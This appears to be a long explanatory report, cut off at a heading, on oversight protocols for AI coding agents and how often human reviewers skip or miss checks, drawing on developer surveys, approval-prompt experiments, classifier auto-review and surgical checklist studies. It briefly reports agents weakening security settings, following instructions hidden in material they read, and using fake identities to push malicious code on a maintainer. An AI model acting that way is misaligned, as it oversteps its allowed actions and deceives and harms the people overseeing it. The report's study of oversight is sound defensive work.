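# Designing AI oversight protocols that remain safe when human overseers only partly comply

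## What oversight protocols ask of reviewers, and how reviewers fall short

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system produces or does and have the power to stop or correct it. AI companies rely on it, and some laws require it. An oversight protocol is a set of rules that specifies who must check which outputs or actions, when they must check them, and what happens after each result. A reviewer is a person whom the protocol requires to check an item and then approve or reject it. Designers usually make a claim about how safe their protocol is, and they tend to assume that reviewers will follow the rules. In practice, reviewers follow them only part of the time. How far the safety claim still holds depends on how often reviewers comply and how well the protocol works when they don't.

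### Where people check

Much of the current interest in oversight concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by running commands, editing files and using other software. Under an approval protocol, the agent needs a person's approval before certain steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a pattern common to the major agent platforms, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information to a human decision-maker, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may work freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it asks for approval to edit files outside its workspace or to run commands that need network access. Sending an action to a human reviewer instead of letting it run is called escalation.

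People also check outputs while a model is in training. Human judges score the model's answers or pick the better of two, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. Careless judging at this stage can change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it later, whereas a careless approval during use lets one action through.

The two forms can overlap, because developers may feed users' approvals back into training. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this could create a loop in which a tired user approves a plan because it reads fluently, the developer counts the approval as a success, and training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and have not measured it.

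### What a guarantee assumes

The guarantees discussed here hold only if the protocol's assumptions hold. Under those assumptions, a logical guarantee rules out harm, while a probabilistic guarantee sets an upper limit on its probability.

Suppose a reviewer examines every change to a company's software before it goes live and rejects every harmful one. Then no harmful change goes live. This argument is valid, but it assumes the reviewer does both every time. If a reviewer approves even one change without reading it, the conclusion no longer follows, and the argument can't be used to estimate how much harm to expect.

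The number in a probabilistic guarantee depends on the same assumption. Suppose that in trials, reviewers who examined every change missed one harmful change in ten. A company that promises the same miss rate in daily use is assuming that its staff will also examine every change. If they examine fewer, the promised rate will be wrong, even though the promise looks just as credible.

Software can enforce some of what an oversight protocol requires of reviewers. A sandbox can block a command from reaching the network until somebody clicks "approve", but it cannot make that person read the command. Anyone who relies on the approval is still assuming that the reviewer thought about it.

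One response is to replace the human reviewer with an AI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a separate AI agent reviews approval requests at the Codex sandbox boundary that would otherwise have interrupted the user. In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions of overeager agents, such as weakening security settings, and 99.3% of those prompted by malicious instructions hidden in material those agents had read. The OpenAI team still does not expect systems of this class "to become a source of deterministic guarantees". Even when no check is skipped, the guarantee is probabilistic because the reviewer can make mistakes.

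The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the EU AI Act's text on human oversight, including a rule for remote biometric identification, the use of AI to recognise people at a distance. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing and border control. The rule requires two confirmations but does not ensure that either person looks carefully at the face. The Act addresses this mainly by requiring that overseers be in a position to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

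*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, discusses reviewers worn down by volume but explicitly excludes failures where "a human principal fails to abide by agreed governance". The exclusion is reasonable for a work on how agents interact, but other work needs to cover those failures. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the assumption that "people will always follow procedures" among the common pitfalls for companies assessing risk.

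### Six ways of not doing the check

The clearest examples in AI come from software developers, many of whom use agents every day. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Participants described their own habits. A developer working alone often sets the rules, so a habit that would breach a company's protocol may not break any rule in that setting. These habits still matter because people bring them to work.

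The most obvious way reviewers depart from a protocol is by skipping the check. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver, would test the generated code and ship it without reading any of it. If the protocol requires a signed review, a manager who checks the file can at least see that it is missing.

When reviewers rubber-stamp, they approve an item without examining it, and the record shows a check that did not take place. Another interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and 20.6% of the survey respondents said they approve requests by default. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. That figure includes hasty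 reviews as well as approvals with no review, and self-reports are only a rough measure of behavior. The next section covers experiments that measure what reviewers catch.

Reviewers also commonly check only part of an item. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they skim requests, and a quarter said they focus on the command or the title. A reviewer can also be thorough about one part of the job and lax about another. Wu and colleagues found that, of the 105 developers in their sample who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review. Careful code review can miss a command that deletes data or exposes a password, because the command may leave no trace in the finished code.

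Some reviewers replace the required check with an easier one. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company. Several treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One explained that test results are easier to review than code. But an agent does not always follow its plan. Good tests may well be more reliable than a tired reader, but they check something different from what the protocol requires the reviewer to check.

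Reviewers approve late when they examine an item when it is too late for a rejection to help. About half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents check the result after the agent has finished. This does little harm when a mistake is easy to undo. But when the agent does something irreversible before it asks for approval, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". In that case, the fault may lie with whoever designed the protocol rather than with the reviewer.

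Finally, people switch the check off. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex users, frustrated by frequent requests, move to a "Full Access" mode in which the sandbox blocks nothing. Others write standing permissions that are far too broad. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Unlike skipping a single check, which lets one item through, changing a setting removes all the later checks, and the user may well forget having done it.

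### Compliance and detection

A reviewer can also do everything the protocol requires and still miss the fault. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month before. The developer complied fully, saying "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but had little ability to detect faults. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents said they found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

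Two rates measure these failures separately. The compliance rate, *c*, is the share of required checks that reviewers carry out. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of checked harmful items that reviewers spot. If skipped checks always end in approval, reviewers block a share *c* × *d* of the harmful items, called the catch rate.

The psychologist James Reason made much the same distinction for industrial inspection. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he lists the conditions under which inspectors fail to detect a defect. One is that something interrupts the inspection before it reaches the defect, which is a shortfall in *c*. Another is that the inspector completes the inspection but is preoccupied, tired or in a hurry, which is a shortfall in *d*. An inspector who finds one defect but misses another close by also falls short in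 *d*.

A harmful change that got through looks the same from outside whether *c* or *d* was low, but the remedies differ. Keeping every change on screen for a full minute before the "approve" button works might raise *c*, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who cannot read Go. A course in Go would raise *d*, but that makes no difference if the reviewer has stopped opening the files.

### Slips and shortcuts

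HSE divides human failure into unintended errors and deliberate violations of rules. Errors include slips (a reviewer means to press "reject" but presses "approve"), lapses (a reviewer puts a change aside to read after lunch and forgets it) and mistakes, in which someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right. HSE says training does not eliminate slips and lapses, because they occur in familiar tasks that people do without concentrating. Better design can make them rarer and less harmful.

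HSE calls violations "usually well-meaning" and traces most of them to a wish to get the job done efficiently. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group concerned with human performance, says most can be explained as rational responses to working arrangements. One of its categories is the situational violation, where nobody could get the job done by following the rules strictly. Reviewing an agent can come close to that. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said there was no way to go through all the permission requests, and another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise describe the heuristics they found as "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations".

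This seems right as a judgement of the people, but the guarantee still fails, because a skipped check catches no harmful changes, whether the reviewer had a good reason or simply forgot. The reasons matter because they make shortcuts predictable. Reviewers take shortcuts because of deadlines, workload and tedium, all of which a designer can foresee, so a protocol that works only if nobody ever takes one has a flaw that its designer could have spotted in advance.

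### A thousand changes a month

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a month to a company's software, and 10 of them are harmful. Two reviewers must both approve a change before it goes live, so a harmful change passes only if both miss it.

Each reviewer catches a harmful change with probability *cd*. If the two reviewers are independent, so that one missing a change doesn't affect the other's chance of missing it, both miss it with probability (1 − *cd*)². On average, 10 × (1 − *cd*)² harmful changes then pass each month. The results below use *d* = 0.9, meaning that a reviewer who really looks spots nine in ten harmful changes.

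| Compliance rate *c* | One reviewer misses | Both miss | Harmful changes that pass each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.036 | about 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | about 3 |

If both reviewers do every check, the company suffers one harmful change roughly every ten months. If each skips one check in ten, the rate is 3.6 times as high. If each skips half, it is thirty times as high, or about three harmful changes a month. A single reviewer who did every check would let through only one a month, so the company would be better off with that reviewer than with two who each skip half their checks.

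A modest fall in compliance has a large effect because a reviewer who does every check misses little. The probability of a miss is 1 − *cd* = (1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *c*). The first term, 1 − *d*, is what a reviewer misses while looking, here 0.1. The second, *d*(1 − *c*), is what skipping adds, which is 0.09 at *c* = 0.9. Skipping one check in ten therefore almost doubles each reviewer's misses, and these increases multiply across the two reviewers.

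A lapse in compliance therefore does more relative harm when reviewers are better at detection. With *d* = 0.99 and full compliance, 0.001 harmful changes pass each month. At *c* = 0.9, about 0.12 pass, more than a hundred times as many, and the company loses most of what it gained by hiring excellent reviewers.

The reviewers themselves would have trouble noticing. At *c* = 0.9, each of them skips 100 changes a month, of which 99 are harmless on average, and the colleague will probably catch the other one. Skipping always saves time and almost never leads to visible trouble, so reviewers come to believe from experience that it is safe.

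The formula simplifies by treating a skipped check as worthless, although a quick look catches some harmful changes. If the reviewers at *c* = 0.5 skim the other half of the changes, and skimming catches three harmful changes in ten, then about 1.6 pass each month instead of 3. The formula also assumes that reviewers skip harmful and harmless changes equally often. The table overstates the risk if they mostly skip safe changes, and understates it if they skip harmful changes more often because those look routine.

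The largest simplification is the assumption that reviewers fail independently. Two reviewers who face the same deadline and read the same persuasive summary from the same agent may well miss the same bad change, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. Multiplying their miss probabilities then understates the risk, and a later section examines by how much.

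## How carefully people review the actions of AI agents

The example of a thousand changes a month assumed that reviewers look at least half the time, and that they spot a harmful change nine times in ten when they look. Reviewers did far worse in an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post explaining a change to its coding agent. Each of 1,053 testers received one dangerous request from a coding agent, and only about one in seven refused it. If two independent reviewers both performed at that level, about 7.5 of the ten harmful changes would go live each month.

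### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor, and they thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

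The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance would shift that figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also ran the commands past an automatic classifier, an AI model that decides whether each action may go ahead, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed about 110.

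| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. Adding a human check after the classifier would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The 5% figure is based on just six refusals, but the difference suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

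Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue or habit is the most natural explanation, but part of the drop could come from differences between the testers in the two groups. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't report whether its timing was random. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may contain more careless testers than the early one.

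A bigger worry is that the result may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if the agent damaged it, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a live product. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents said they are more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. The lack of personal stakes may well have had the larger effect. If so, developers working on their own systems would catch more than 13.6%, but nobody has published the equivalent experiment on them.

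Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a low human score. The post announced that from 14 August new sessions on several paid plans would rely on the classifier by default instead of asking the user, and the experiment was a large part of the case for this change. Anthropic both commissioned and reported the study, and "clearly dangerous" commands may be the kind that a classifier recognises best. These are good reasons for someone else to repeat the experiment, though they don't make the count of 143 wrong. Anthropic conceded in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for a user who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment compares the classifier with how people typically review actions, and a company that trains and pays reviewers may get more careful review than that.

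In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on his blog, Willison (2026) agreed that people who must keep clicking "OK" will not behave safely. He pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and he wanted independent confirmation of the post's separate claims about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

### What an approval rate can show

The same post reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. The inference is weak, as the company partly acknowledges when it says that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

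Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A careful reviewer refuses every harmful request, and also refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones because they are unnecessary or badly timed. A colleague reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random. Both approve about 97% of requests, but the careful reviewer's catch rate is 100% and the colleague's is 3%.

If a share *p* of requests is harmful, and reviewers refuse a share *k* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the overall refusal rate is *pk* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *p* is tiny, this rate depends almost entirely on *f*, so a company that tracks only its reviewers' approval rate will learn almost nothing about what share of harmful requests they catch.

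Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, but only 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic cites the gap as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. They may, since a plan is written in ordinary language and a command often isn't. But a plan is also much more likely to need changing. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described planning as a negotiation in which they question a draft, add details and ask for another version. Rejecting a plan is often just a step in writing it, so the 39% rejection rate shows that users read plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous one.

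The figures on switched-off prompts are more informative because they relate directly to compliance. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. If a protocol required approval of every action, *c* would be zero in those sessions, no matter how attentive the user was. Across all sessions, it could not exceed 0.75 unless the sessions without prompts contained fewer actions than the others. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules are as broad as the "python" rules that OpenAI found among its staff. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

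Some of these choices lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems that agents caused with people's files, and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. These reports can't show how often switching off the prompts leads to damage, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

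### Did the testers skip the check or miss the danger?

The 13.6% is a catch rate, *c* × *d*. Neither *c* nor *d* can be above 1, so both must be at least 0.136, but the experiment cannot separate them further. The count of 143 is consistent with testers reading only 15% of requests and recognising 90% of the dangerous commands in them, or with testers reading 90% of requests and recognising 15%.

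scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some of the commands are attacks. The data cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine.

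Few of these players skipped the check, because they had come to look for threats and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats (although 7% approved every prompt). Their results are therefore closer to a measure of *d* than of *cd*. If Anthropic's testers could have recognised a dangerous command 88% of the time, their compliance rate was about 0.15; if they could have done so two thirds of the time, it was about 0.20. In either case, most of them approved the command without really reading it.

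This estimate is rough because the experiment and the game involved different people and commands. People also look harder when they expect every third command to be an attack than when they have just seen fifty harmless ones, so *d* was probably lower in Anthropic's experiment than in the game, which would make *c* higher than estimated. Still, skipping was a large part of the problem unless testers were remarkably bad at recognising "clearly dangerous" commands.

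Players of the game missed 52.5% of attacks across the three commands that hid an attack behind a familiar script name, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. They did worst on "npm run analyze", a command that runs a script stored in the project. They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed the text of the script, which sent data to an outside server. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out a folder of temporary build files. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

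### Busy reviewers who miss the fault

In a smaller experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed people through the whole process of checking an AI agent's code and recorded where they went wrong. The 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct function, one with a visible defect that made the supplied automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that passed those checks but broke a stated requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing over a function.

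Participants had little trouble with visible defects. A comment beside the failed check pointed to the problem, and they could not submit a function until the checks passed. Without that signal, they found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

Few of the misses came from doing nothing. In one task, the code had to add up members' charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance that should have been zero and wasn't. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

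| Participants … | Tasks |
|---|---|
| did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. In five tasks, the participant had proof of the defect on screen but did not recognise it.

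The split of these failures between compliance (*c*) and detection (*d*) depends on how the protocol words the duty. If the rule is "check the code yourself", participants complied in 65 of 71 tasks, so *c* is 0.92. Counting a defect as detected when the participant fixed it, they detected 28 defects in those 65 tasks, so *d* is 0.43. If the rule asks for a check aimed at the task's own requirements, they complied in 40 tasks and fixed 26 defects, so *c* is 0.56 and *d* is 0.65. Participants behaved the same way in both calculations, but the vaguer rule counts weaker checks as compliance, which raises *c* and lowers *d*.

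Participants usually didn't realize when they had failed to fix a defect. They rated their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5, and gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix a silent defect. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. After they saw how their solutions had done, their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

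After that feedback, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first round. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often when they did, so the gain was in *d*. Practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are paying attention, and their activity may be a worse one. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent a larger share of the time without typing (62%, against 43% for those who missed it), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate success from failure, but time did. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

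The 39% is an average over six planted defects, and fix rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different set of defects could have given a very different figure. One participant also said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort. The pattern in the table is a more durable finding than the average, and it shows that people can work hard at a check without ever looking in the right place.

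### When attention drops

Developers report a decline similar to the one in Anthropic's data. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher because the answers are self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar things.

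Good performance has a similar effect. Of the respondents, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has worked reliably several times. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Watching less closely is reasonable when a tool's mistakes are frequent and small, but, as with skipped checks, a long run without trouble is little evidence about the risk of rare, serious harm.

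A visible failure can make reviewers attentive again, though perhaps only briefly. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible one. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that the effect is brief.

The work itself can also make careful review difficult. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found the agent's code slow to read because they had not written it and there was a lot of it. When they asked the agent for a correction, it might also change other parts of the code, so they had to review everything again. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when the participants were giving agents fairly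 small tasks that were quick to check at the end. Leaving the check until the end is harder with longer tasks. Among the respondents to Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

People review some requests more carefully than others, which is the best reason not to read too much into an average. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent was confined to a sandbox, where it could do less damage. If most of the harm comes from requests that look risky, this selective attention protects people better than their overall carelessness suggests. But harmful requests can also look routine, as "npm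 run analyze" does, and in Anthropic's experiment even clearly dangerous commands mostly got through.

Knowing about the dangers does not seem to be enough to make people review actions carefully. Wu and colleagues found that developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than developers who were not. This may be because heavy users both hear more about incidents and face more approval prompts. The survey data cannot confirm that explanation, but they do not support the hope that a warning will fix the problem.

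### Where reviewers do better

The most encouraging experiment tested people with no software background. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Thirty-four of them had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions. Eleven actions were needed for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

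The 34 reviewers blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they could clearly tell the two apart. They took only about eight seconds per action. The 59.6% may understate their care, because 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Excluding that action, the figure rises to 68%.

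Several features of the set-up could explain why the reviewers did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, rather than 50 or more. Nearly two in five actions were excessive, so refusing soon became a normal response. The reviewers had also judged eight examples of what an assistant might do before they started. Yan did not vary these features separately, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The study does show that approving actions one at a time can work, although about a third of the reviewers still let the assistant read private messages.

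Experienced developers may also supervise differently. New users of Claude Code let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). However, in Anthropic's usage data, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with about ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening.

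That is plausible, and it may be the better strategy for reversible mistakes, but it gives much less protection against a command that does its damage in a second. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. Most of that is quality control, so a higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions.

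Some reviewers read everything. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* approved every line of the agent's code individually, because colleagues had to make decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Having to answer questions about the code in a meeting seems to have been a strong reason to read it. In July 2026, an agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. A human maintainer refused it, but according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

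## How often required checks are done in hospitals, cockpits and test cars

In field studies of surgical teams, nurses and airline pilots, compliance with mandatory checks ranges from about 1% to over 99%, depending partly on the job and partly on what the observers counted as a check. These workers are trained for their jobs, hold licences they could lose, and have patients or passengers present. Reviewing the actions of AI agents is a new job, and most people who do it have none of these, so one would expect them to carry out checks less faithfully.

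### Surgical checklists

Surgical teams go through the World Health Organization's 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist in three parts: the sign-in before anaesthesia, the time-out before the first incision and the sign-out at the end of the operation. In the first international trial, complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8% (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*). Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist within a few years, and some governments made it compulsory.

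Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012, *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*) reviewed the records of 25,513 adults at a Dutch hospital to find out whether the checklist's benefit came from completing it or just from a greater awareness of safety. After the checklist became compulsory, teams completed all of it for 4,353 of 11,151 patients (39%). The median number of items completed was 16 of the 22 on that hospital's version.

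The study reports odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of death with the odds before the checklist was introduced. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths. Later papers quote two different sets of ratios. Urbach and colleagues give 0.23 for patients with a complete checklist, 1.16 for a partial one and 1.57 for none. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* gives 0.44 for complete and 1.09 for partial. The first set is probably the raw comparison and the second the one adjusted for differences between patients. If so, adjustment cut the apparent reduction in the odds of death from 77% to 56%, which means healthier patients were getting the complete checklists.

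The odds ratio of 1.57 also suggests that teams skipped the checklist with patients who were already in danger. A team that ignores the checklist works as every team did before it existed, so its patients should die at about the old rate. Instead, their odds of death were 57% higher than before the checklist. Skipping it can't have made surgery more dangerous than it used to be, unless teams had dropped older precautions because they now had a list.

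For *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* (2016), Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues placed a full-time researcher in each of five English hospitals, where the surgical checklist was already mandatory. From March 2010 to June 2011, the researchers recorded which parts of it the teams completed for 6,714 patients and what happened to those patients before they went home.

| Parts completed | Share of operations | Patients with a complication | Adjusted odds ratio |
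|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 16.9% | 1 (the baseline) |
| One | 4.0% | 15.2% | 0.98 |
| Two | 30.6% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| All three | 62.1% | 9.7% | 0.57 |

Only the last ratio clearly differs from 1 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.87). Mayer and colleagues found no effect on deaths, but with only 59 deaths, they could easily have missed an effect.

### Sicker patients, hurried teams or worse care

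The pattern in the table could appear even if the checklist had no effect, because teams may finish it less often for patients who are already more likely to have complications. The table therefore doesn't establish that each extra part of the checklist prevents more harm. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 900 are stable and have a 10% chance of a complication, while 100 are unstable and have a 40% chance, whether or not the checklist is finished. If teams finish it for 70% of the stable patients and 20% of the unstable ones, the complication rate is 10.9% among patients with a finished checklist and 16.9% among the rest. The real gap was smaller, at 9.7% against 14.0%.

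*Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality* covers 5,145 surgical records, 62 of which had an incomplete checklist. The stated reason was an absent team member, usually the surgeon, in 26 of those cases and an unstable patient in 17.

Mayer and colleagues adjusted for age, type of surgery, emergencies and a risk score that covers factors from heart disease to blood loss during the operation. The odds ratio for a complete checklist barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.57. This is evidence against sicker patients being the main explanation in these hospitals, at least as far as the score measures sickness. The adjustment does not account for differences between teams, and a team that finishes its checklists may also give antibiotics on time and speak up when something looks wrong. Mayer and colleagues say they could not tell how much completion reflected the safety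 attitudes a team already had.

The sign-out gives another reason for doubt. Teams that completed two parts nearly always completed the first two, so the main difference between them and teams that completed all three is the sign-out. The complication rate was 13.6% without it and 9.7% with it. But the sign-out comes after the operation, and consists of tasks such as counting the swabs, labelling specimens and agreeing what to watch for in recovery. These surely prevent some harm, but they seem unlikely to prevent more than a quarter of all complications. A team that has time for a sign-out has probably had an operation that went to plan.

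None of this shows that a half-done checklist is worse than none. People worry that it might be, because a partial check can give a team false confidence. In both studies, the adjusted results for partial completion are close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. Partial completion seems to help little, and the benefit of full completion is probably real but smaller than the raw figures suggest.

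### Ontario's 98 per cent

Urbach and colleagues avoided the sorting of patients by including everyone who had surgery, whatever their individual teams did. At 101 Ontario hospitals, they compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted the checklist (109,341 procedures) with a three-month period afterwards (106,370). The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98% from then on. Typically a coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, decided whether the team had completed it.

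These results are hard to reconcile with the 36% reduction in complications in the first trial. Their confidence interval allows a reduction of about 10% at most. If a properly done checklist prevents 36% of complications and a badly done one prevents none, Ontario's teams did it properly in at most 28% of operations (0.10 ÷ 0.36). Otherwise, the checklist prevents far less than 36%.

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote in an editorial that where a checklist is compulsory, "the person responsible for documentation will ensure that all boxes are ticked" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*). The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped to run the first trial, made a similar complaint in The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t*, comparing the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows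 whether the patients took the drug.

Studies that checked how surgical teams used safety checklists found that the teams often left them incomplete. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found that 93% of charts for the gynaecological operations it covered contained the form, but staff had ticked every item in only 22%. The same paper describes an Australian study in which teams used the checklist at the start of 99% of operations and at the end of 2%. Observers in Britain saw teams comply with the presurgical part only 55% of the time, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

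Low compliance may be only part of the explanation for Ontario's result. Urbach and colleagues point out that staff in the earlier trials knew they were being studied and may have worked more carefully because of it, and that journals are more likely to publish successes. South Carolina later ran a voluntary programme, and Infection Control Today reported that deaths after surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed it. That is encouraging, but hospitals that finish a five-year voluntary programme are unusual, as are teams that finish every checklist.

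The Ontario figure shows why the source of *c* matters to anyone who runs an oversight protocol. If the people who must do the check also report whether they did it, a reported rate of 98% is weak evidence of how often they did it.

### Two nurses and one opinion

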